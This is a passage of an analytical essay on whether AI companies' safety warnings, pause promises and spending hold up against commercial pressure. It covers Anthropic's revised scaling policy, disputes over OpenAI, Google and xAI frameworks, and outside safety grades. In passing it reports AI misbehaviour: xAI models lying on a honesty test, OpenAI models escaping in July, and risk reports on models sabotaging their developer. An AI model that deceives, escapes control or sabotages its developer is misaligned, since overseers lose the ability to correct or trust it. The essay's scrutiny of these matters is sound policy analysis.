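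Investors did not seem to mind Amodei's next warning. On 30 November he proposed a legal limit on how soon a developer may use a new model to improve its successor, and Anthropic delayed a stage of its own next model's training by at least six weeks. Its shares rose by about 8% that morning, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that draws on Reuters. That added over $130 billion to the company's value. If investors had expected the delay to cost Anthropic many sales, the price should have fallen. But share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have liked the prospect of a law that slowed Anthropic's rivals.

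Frightening people also hurts the companies' business. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei had helped turn the public against AI, which has fed opposition to new data centres. Amodei answered that the hostility was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that companies would overcome it only by delivering real benefits, such as cures for diseases (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Anthropic's prospectus also fits poorly with the theory that the warnings are advertising, because Mowshowitz found that it played down the danger when addressing people who were about to buy the shares.

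A second possible gain for the companies is regulation that small competitors cannot afford. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Following a safety rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for an audit, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue on it, based on its third-quarter pace of about $67 billion a year. A start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 40%.

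Large companies may not need a law to benefit from safety warnings. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, thinks the leading developers are building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and chip suppliers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026).

The cost of an audit would make little difference to a company building a frontier model, though. Anthropic spent billions of dollars on training in 2025, and a rival that could raise that much could also pay $20 million for an audit. Computing costs already keep small companies out of this market, so safety rules would protect Anthropic mainly if they also applied to companies that train cheaper models or give their models away.

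Even a rule that favours large companies may be worth having. Kahn compares AI with restaurants: big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and their customers are better off with the rules.

Critics also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is doing now. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that military AI systems are "already used to kill people". The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry's power, makes a similar complaint about 2023, when fears for humanity's survival dominated the British government's AI summit. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, called for action on harms people were already suffering in a speech she gave nearby.

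This criticism does not fit Anthropic well, because the company spent much of 2026 in a public dispute with the Pentagon about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei's September essay also relied on a hacking incident that had already happened. The incident happened at OpenAI, which was convenient for him, but he added that Anthropic had had similar, less severe ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction argument in 2025 by showing headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Legislators have limited time, however, so they might still neglect one subject for the other.

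Finally, a company that raises the alarm is well placed to propose the remedy. Stoller's main complaint is that the companies are asking to write their own rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and an equal slowdown for all developers would tend to keep the leader in front. Amodei compared his plan to place METR evaluators inside AI companies to the use of supervisors inside banks. Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while METR cannot fine anybody.

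### Why a sincere company would ask for the same rules

A developer that honestly wanted to slow down would also ask for rules that bind everyone, because by the economists' models it would lose business to its rivals if it slowed down alone. Anthropic made roughly this case in June 2026. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow" frontier development or temporarily halt it, according to Quartz (2026). They thought a pause would hold only if all the leading developers took part and could prove they were complying, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

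In September Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A sincere company would find that attractive, and so would one that only wanted to protect its lead. Two facts about a company's conduct would help tell them apart, namely whether it supports rules that hurt it more than its rivals and whether it lobbies for what its executives request in speeches. It would also help to know whether those executives said the same things before they had money at stake, and whether scientists outside the companies agree with them.

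### Rules that would hurt the company more than its rivals

Anthropic supported SB 53, a 2025 California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption and that tens of thousands of start-ups worked with the company. "Damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us," he wrote. In August 2026 he said that the company tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones.

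The exemption is good evidence against Sacks's charge that Anthropic wanted rules only it could afford, but weaker evidence that Anthropic will make a real sacrifice. The company had first published its own safety framework in 2023, so SB 53 required little new of it, and the law also bound OpenAI and Google.

Amodei's proposal of November 2026 would burden developers much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits on self-improving AI among five principles for legislation. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so such a wait would be a serious constraint on the company. For now it has adopted a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants in law. A company might choose the shorter wait because it feared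 its rivals or because it wanted credit for a minor gesture. The six-week delay in training is harder to dismiss, although outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had other reasons for it, such as a shortage of chips.

Some of Anthropic's other positions would hurt competitors more than itself. It opposes selling advanced American chips to China, whose companies make cheaper open-weight models that compete with Claude. It has also stopped selling its own services to Chinese-controlled companies, which Amodei says cost it significant revenue. Amodei wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" but address their particular risks. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so those rules would not burden it. The risks may be real, since nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but the rules Anthropic supports on safety grounds would also serve its commercial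 interest.

### Speeches and lobbying

In 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that regulation of AI was "essential". Fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to document and review the safety of their most advanced models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The AI Now Institute describes OpenAI's change of position as part of a wider reversal, in which companies insisted they were "pro-regulation" in 2023 and dropped that position once politicians turned against regulation.

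OpenAI had called for regulation in general but opposed SB 1047, objecting that the bill might slow progress and that such rules should come from the federal government. A company can reasonably favour regulation and dislike a particular bill. But this bill was narrow and would have placed little burden on small companies, while costing OpenAI money. OpenAI's opposition therefore looks more like ordinary reluctance to pay for safety than a plan to burden small competitors.

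Anthropic wavered over the same bill, first opposing SB 1047 and then telling Newsom that the "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this." Its record has been more consistent since. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have freed Anthropic and other developers from state rules. Anthropic could have kept quiet if it only wanted to look concerned, but it called the ban "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

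In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei complained that legislation was moving far too slowly and asked for compulsory testing of advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that his proposal went further than Trump's executive order on AI. Anthropic's lobbying has therefore matched its speeches better than OpenAI's did in 2024. OpenAI's support for common standards will be easier to judge when a legislature turns them into binding rules.

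### What the same people said before they had money at stake

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the commercial explanations "clearly false", largely because the executives held these views before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei was discussing whether superintelligent AI might destroy humanity. In a 2017 podcast interview, when he was an OpenAI employee, he said he hoped the organisations developing AI could be made to cooperate on safety. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

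Other people have risked or given up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing a promise not to criticise it, although he risked losing shares worth $2 million. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares.

These histories make it very unlikely that the executives invented their fears to sell shares. Even Karpf (2026), a severe critic, writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the warnings are not "just marketing hype", but adds that the insiders' belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. An opinion from 2013 also doesn't explain why a company repeats it in a particular month, or why it prefers one remedy to another.

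A company's leaders may also disagree. Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested in 2017 that OpenAI could avoid a dangerous arms race by forming a coalition of AI developers. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how to raise more money and "How do we win?" Someone can therefore write a sincere warning that also suits colleagues who care mainly about winning.

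### Scientists outside the companies

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball describes the extinction story as one the AI industry has imposed. If he were right, researchers without ties to the industry should be much less worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

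Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. Hinton worked for Google until 2023, so he is not a perfect example of an independent scientist, but he left to speak about the danger. LeCun is not worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

People can also profit from dismissing the danger, as LeCun's position shows. Axios made a similar point about Sacks and his White House colleagues, who came from wealthy Silicon Valley technology circles and had their own interest in light regulation. The survey is better evidence than the opinion of anyone with a company to protect. It supports the claim that the danger deserves attention, but the researchers who answered it were not endorsing Anthropic's proposals. Many of them could believe in the danger and still want someone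 else to write the rules.

### How a company can profit from warnings and still neglect safety

Shoker and Coxon disagree about which danger matters most, but each thinks developers give too little attention to a serious one. A developer could be spending too little on preventing cyberattacks or on the safety of military systems even if talk of extinction were only advertising. If the danger of extinction is real, a developer can profit from describing it without spending money to reduce it.

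In the earlier example of two companies, a month of testing was worth $50 million to a company that would lose $200 million in profit if it waited and its rival did not. Suppose public warnings would earn the company another $100 million by making its model sound powerful. It would earn that money whether or not it tested, so it would issue the warnings and skip the test. It would test only if customers could see that it had, and if their approval was worth more than $150 million to it.

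## Whether safety commitments and spending hold when they become costly

A developer gives up little by warning people about AI, but some developers have also promised, in their safety frameworks, to hold back a model if it became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Keeping that promise could cost them billions of dollars. It was easy to keep while no model came near the danger levels set in the frameworks. The most direct test of whether profit outweighs safety is what companies did as their models got closer to those levels. Anthropic's record is the easiest to check, because it publishes every version of its framework.

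### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. The protections required depended on what a model could do. For example, once a model could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have protections called ASL-3 against misuse of the model and theft of it by criminals. Anthropic would treat a model as above the danger level unless it could show otherwise.

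If the protections were not ready, Anthropic would look for a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete it if the problem was theft. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

A footnote allowed an exception. If a rival was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own protections, because doing so would add little to the total danger. It would have to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, shows that this exception had grown. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.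 From the second version, in 2024, it required only a less careful rival.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved most of the expensive measures to the second list, adding that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

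| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a dangerous model | Pause training, and withdraw the model if stopgaps fail | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its rivals can show that their own models are safe |
| Rivals are less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards but need not add the stronger ones |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required at the highest danger levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
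| Plans for future safeguards | Requirements, many of them still undefined | A public "Roadmap" of specific goals, which are not binding |
| Reports on danger | Summaries of tests when a model is released | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones, which it raises if rivals are careful or far behind. This change did not weaken any protection Anthropic already had.

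Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply in few situations. One applies only if Anthropic is in the lead, which requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Such evidence is hard to imagine while OpenAI is close behind. The other applies only if every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that it is safe, so it no longer applies if even one cannot.

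Anthropic has since moved back slightly. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other situations too, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it promises that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This promise is almost impossible to break, because Anthropic could consider pausing and decide not to. The July version was still in force on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

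### The reasons for the change

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they did not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models came out before such studies could finish. Second, governments had become more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety. Third, no single company could provide some of the later protections. RAND, an American research organisation, had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

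Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a more openly competitive reason, telling TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead" (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

The fullest account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent this kind of policy in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next danger levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect a model from foreign spies by then without pausing development, perhaps for years. He thought a pause would be a mistake because some rivals would treat it as an opportunity.

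He also said that, because of the threat of a pause, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher levels could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

This is some of the best evidence that commercial interests affect safety work, because it comes from an insider with good reason to play it down. It also suggests that a safety promise gives a company's staff a reason to find nothing wrong when a test result could cost the company billions of dollars and the company runs and interprets the test itself. Karnofsky expects honest reporting to be easier now that bad results no longer stop development. That may well be true, but bad results will then also do less to protect people.

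One event may support his view about honesty. Anthropic had just activated part of its safety policy when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Few companies would choose that week to announce that their product had become more dangerous. But the article is an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, so it is weak evidence.

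Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and so has a large financial interest in the company. This makes his admission of pressure more believable and his argument against pausing less so. Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem", in which each company would be more careful if the others were, but Karnofsky writes that he does not see the race as a coordination problem, because some companies would race whatever the others did. A truce between the leading companies could bring the old promise back if Anthropic is right, but only a government could do so if Karnofsky is.

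### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic never broke the commitment to pause in its old policy, but it withdrew that commitment before having to act on it. It wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and reckless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen".

Many people had still relied on the promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. But he accepts that the policy gave the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

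The footnote and Anthropic's right to revise the policy were public, so careful readers in 2025 would have known the promise was conditional. But most people do not read footnotes, and employees who called the policy binding did not correct the impression that the promise was unconditional. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how much the company benefited from people believing its promises. Part of the answer comes from Amodei, who wrote in November that many recruits had joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. A well-known promise to pause could have attracted staff for more than two years without delaying the company's training.

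The promise was never enforceable in court. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, that document defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

Anthropic had already made a change that attracted less attention. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), a forum post from that month, reports that Anthropic's testers had found the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic argued that novices were much more likely to trick a public model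 into helping them than to get a stolen copy from an employee. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it at any time, and it changed the standard only days before having to meet it.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

Other developers have also made their promises depend on rivals. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised not to release a model that it rated a "high" risk after safeguards, and not to develop one further if it rated the risk "critical". In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

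Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, promised in May 2024 that if a model approached a danger level before safeguards were ready, it would put the model on hold or take extra steps, such as more precise tests. In February 2025 it wrote that its use of this safety framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar measures.

OpenAI's clause about rivals is the most demanding of the three, because OpenAI cannot quietly lower its standards and cite a competitor later. But all three companies now treat a rival's carelessness as a possible reason to be less careful themselves. If each company's caution depends on its rivals' caution, a developer that never made a safety commitment can lead all three to weaken theirs.

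Companies may also break the rules they still have. Gallagher, who works for the Midas Project, reports three disputed cases. The Midas Project tracks changes to developers' safety policies and campaigns for stronger ones.

The case against OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026 and rated "high" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the requirement was ambiguously worded and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found no ambiguity in the wording. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it makes the safeguards depend on an ability the company cannot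 reliably measure.

Google had promised new safety tests whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's safety tests applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model. If so, Google put the new model into use a week earlier by publishing its test results late, though it may well have run the tests on time.

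xAI committed the clearest breach. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. xAI may have improved its training just enough to meet the limit, or it may have trained the model with the limit in mind. In either case, the numerical limit seems to have influenced what the company released, which a vague promise would not have done.

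### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 edition, for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The reviewers relied mostly on published policies, research and news reports, along with a survey that five of the companies completed.

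Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The industry's weakest category was "existential safety", meaning companies' plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause at specified danger levels, and called this "moving the goalposts".

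The grades are partly a matter of opinion. The reviewers included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who are publicly worried about advanced AI, and a panel of sceptics would probably have graded differently. None of the three companies that failed had answered the survey, so the index may partly measure how willing a company is to talk about its work. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt, since their customers can add whatever controls they need. The finding about abandoned promises depends much less on who was judging, because anyone can compare Anthropic's two policies and see that the promise was removed.

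In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether 16 companies were keeping the voluntary public commitments they had made to the White House two years earlier. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study could judge only what companies had disclosed, so a zero may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of security.

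A company that has broken a promise can also get a perfect score for keeping promises by lowering the promise to match what it already does, although its models are no safer. This weakness in the scores matters more as frameworks change. For example, Anthropic is much less likely to break its 2026 policy than its 2025 one, whatever it spends on safety.

### Staff and computing power

Spending figures would be a better test than promises, since a company could keep its promises vague and still spend heavily on safety, but very few figures are available. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. She calls the investment in these jobs a rounding error compared with the money going into more powerful models.

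Her estimate is rough, and job titles are a poor guide to who does safety work. When Anthropic built filters to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, engineers had to fit them into its products and make them run cheaply. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decided which of them to exempt. Karnofsky describes all of this as necessary for the protections to work, but most of those employees would not appear in a count of safety researchers. Conversely, some people with "safety" in their title mainly make the product more pleasant to use.

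Anthropic has occasionally attached numbers to its promises. In its original 2023 policy, it planned to use 1% of its computing power on getting a model to show the worst it could do in a test, and to repeat its main tests every three months. In October 2024 it replaced the 1% with a general aim of matching the effort that attackers were likely to make, and it lengthened the interval to six months. It said the three-month schedule had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. That may be true, but outsiders can check a percentage or a date much more easily than a general aim. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic expected its security standard to require 5% to 10% of its employees. Williams and Freund wanted the 2026 policy to guarantee a minimum of staff or money for its safety goals.

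OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it didn't include computing power secured later. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold in those four years, the pledged amount would be only 2% of it.

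People familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it did not get even that, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who jointly led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it. Leike announced later that month that he was joining Anthropic, a competitor, but his complaint agrees with what Fortune's sources said.

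A shortage of chips explains much of what happened. ChatGPT's popularity after 2022 meant that OpenAI could sell nearly all its computing power, so the pledge became expensive almost as soon as the company made it. The pledge was specific and public, and it cost much more than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI had learned nothing new about safety that would mean the team needed less computing power.

### Restraint that cost money

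Companies have also held back when no rule required it. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and still has far more users. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" on many occasions. The decision not to release Claude that summer probably cost it the most.

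The ASL-3 protections are another example. Anthropic activated them in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its model would help novices make biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high, though it had spent money and annoyed customers to guard against it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy much like the old one. If he is right, the policy changed how the company spent its money, at least when the cost was moderate.

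In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to selected companies and organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic gave up sales of its best model to everyone else, but it also gained enormous publicity for how capable the model was, so the net cost is hard to judge.

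Anthropic's policy had not required it to restrict the model. In 2025 the company had listed cyberattacks as an ability to keep assessing, but Williams and Freund noticed that its new policy in February dropped them. Two months later it restricted a model because of that danger. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be careful without binding itself in advance. It also shows that it may be hard to predict what a company will do from its framework.

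OpenAI's best-known act of restraint is the pause in training its most advanced models that its spokesperson described in September 2026. The pause came after its models escaped in July, when the company obviously needed to find out what had gone wrong. How much it cost depends on how long it lasted and whether OpenAI could use the idle chips for other work, such as serving customers. A pause is also easier to defend to investors after an accident than before one, and the promises in the frameworks were meant to prevent such accidents.

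At the end of November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's sales were about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, so if the next model would have raised them by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost roughly $800 million in sales. That is a large cost to take on voluntarily, but it is far less than the $130 billion by which the company's value rose on the morning of the announcement.

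The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve its successor is a much smaller sacrifice. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Staff can presumably keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the research slows but doesn't stop.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 instead of stopping. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He assumes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and an extremely powerful AI, in which case the waiting periods would add only 84 days in total. Anthropic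 itself calls the waiting period an experiment and a small first step.

Anthropic has so far kept several of the promises that replaced the old one. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and by November it had begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, as Amodei had promised in September. One Roadmap goal was to get better at finding ways around its own protections against biological weapons than all the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. Anthropic chose these goals because it thought it could achieve them, and had "moderate confidence" in this one. Keeping such promises shows that the company is organised and takes them seriously, but is little evidence of whether it would keep one that threatened its market position.

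### Commercial pressure, new knowledge or bad drafting

A company might weaken a promise because keeping it has become too expensive, because the company has learned something, or because the promise was badly written. Anthropic's critics favour the first explanation, and Karnofsky mostly favours the third. Anthropic's announcement contains all three.

Anthropic was under commercial pressure when it changed the policy. A week before the new version came out, Fortune quoted Dario Amodei as saying that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible." He added that Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year. It had just raised $30 billion from investors who expected that growth. But Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for a year, so the money raised that month cannot have prompted it. The new policy also appeared on the day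 Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum about military use, but that was probably a coincidence for the same reason.

The timing of a change can also hint at its motive. New knowledge may prompt a change at any time, whereas a company that simply wants to avoid a costly requirement will tend to act just before it has to comply. By this test, the narrowing of the security standard eight days before Anthropic had to meet it looks suspicious. The withdrawal of the pause looks less so, since Anthropic's leaders thought the next danger levels might be up to two years away. Karnofsky argued that waiting until the last moment would have sent a much worse signal to other companies.

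If a company revises its safety policy because it is learning, it should find some rules too lax and others too strict. Anthropic has tightened parts of its policy. It added the risk that an AI system might sabotage the company from within, and it now reports on some models that it has not released. But the major revisions of 2024 and 2026 both weakened its promise to pause, and only the short additions since April have strengthened it.

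The danger level for AI that automates AI research has moved in the same direction. In 2025 Anthropic had to make a written case that the risks were acceptable once a model could do a junior researcher's job. In February 2026 it dropped that level and kept a higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. In July it clarified that AI must speed up progress overall. If research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI doubled it again, Anthropic would not count the level as reached, because the total pace would be unchanged, even though the models would be contributing as much to progress as all other causes together. Anthropic has a sensible reason, since it wants to detect a sudden acceleration and has found one hard to define, but the level has become harder to reach as Claude has taken over more of the company's work.

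Bad drafting is the most convincing explanation for some of the details. Anthropic had promised protections for its most dangerous models without deciding what they were, and no company in the world could have met one of the possible standards. If Anthropic had only wanted to correct this, it could have kept its promise to pause and tied it to protections that were difficult but possible. It considered making the later standards easy to meet but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it removed the promise to pause, a decision that is hard to explain without competition. Karnofsky acknowledges this when he writes that no frontier developer would really stop for long on its own because of such a policy.

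Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They think Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway, and that it is better for a company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it will not keep. This is a persuasive defence of Anthropic's candour, but in making it they concede the critics' main point, that a company will not keep a promise of this kind once doing so would mean falling behind.

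Internal records would help to settle how much each cause mattered if they showed who first proposed a change, whether the safety staff supported it and whether anyone had estimated what the old promise would cost. Without such records, Anthropic's response to a law binding every developer would be a useful test. If Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days became law and Anthropic complied without seeking exemptions, that would suggest that fear of its rivals had kept its own wait down to 14 days. If it lobbied for a shorter period even though its rivals were bound too, the more likely explanation would be that it did not want to pay for the delay.

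## Whether public assurances of adequate safeguards can be relied on

Several developers have weakened the promises in their safety frameworks. To judge whether the models already in use are safe, customers and officials depend mostly on the developers' own system cards, risk reports and interviews. A company that profited from underweighting safety would have a motive to exaggerate how safe its models are in all of these.

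### What developers claim

A developer that calls its safeguards adequate may mean that the safeguards exist, that a model passed certain tests, or that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

Even an assurance that a safeguard exists, which should be the easiest kind to get right, can mislead. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but for the next eleven months they did not run on contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August 2026 risk report. Until then, anyone who had read that the filters were in place would have assumed they covered these conversations too.

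Developers' claims about safety tests are often more modest than they look. OpenAI publishes figures online on how often its models state falsehoods, produce harmful content or can be manipulated into breaking their rules. It describes these results as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI does not offer a good score as a promise that the model is safe, though a customer could easily take it for one. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, accepts that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that some failures appear only once the public is using a model.

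Anthropic also makes claims about the risk that remains. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's summer 2025 models for misalignment, meaning actions that the developer did not authorise and would not want. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate to "low". Someone given only that word cannot tell whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million.

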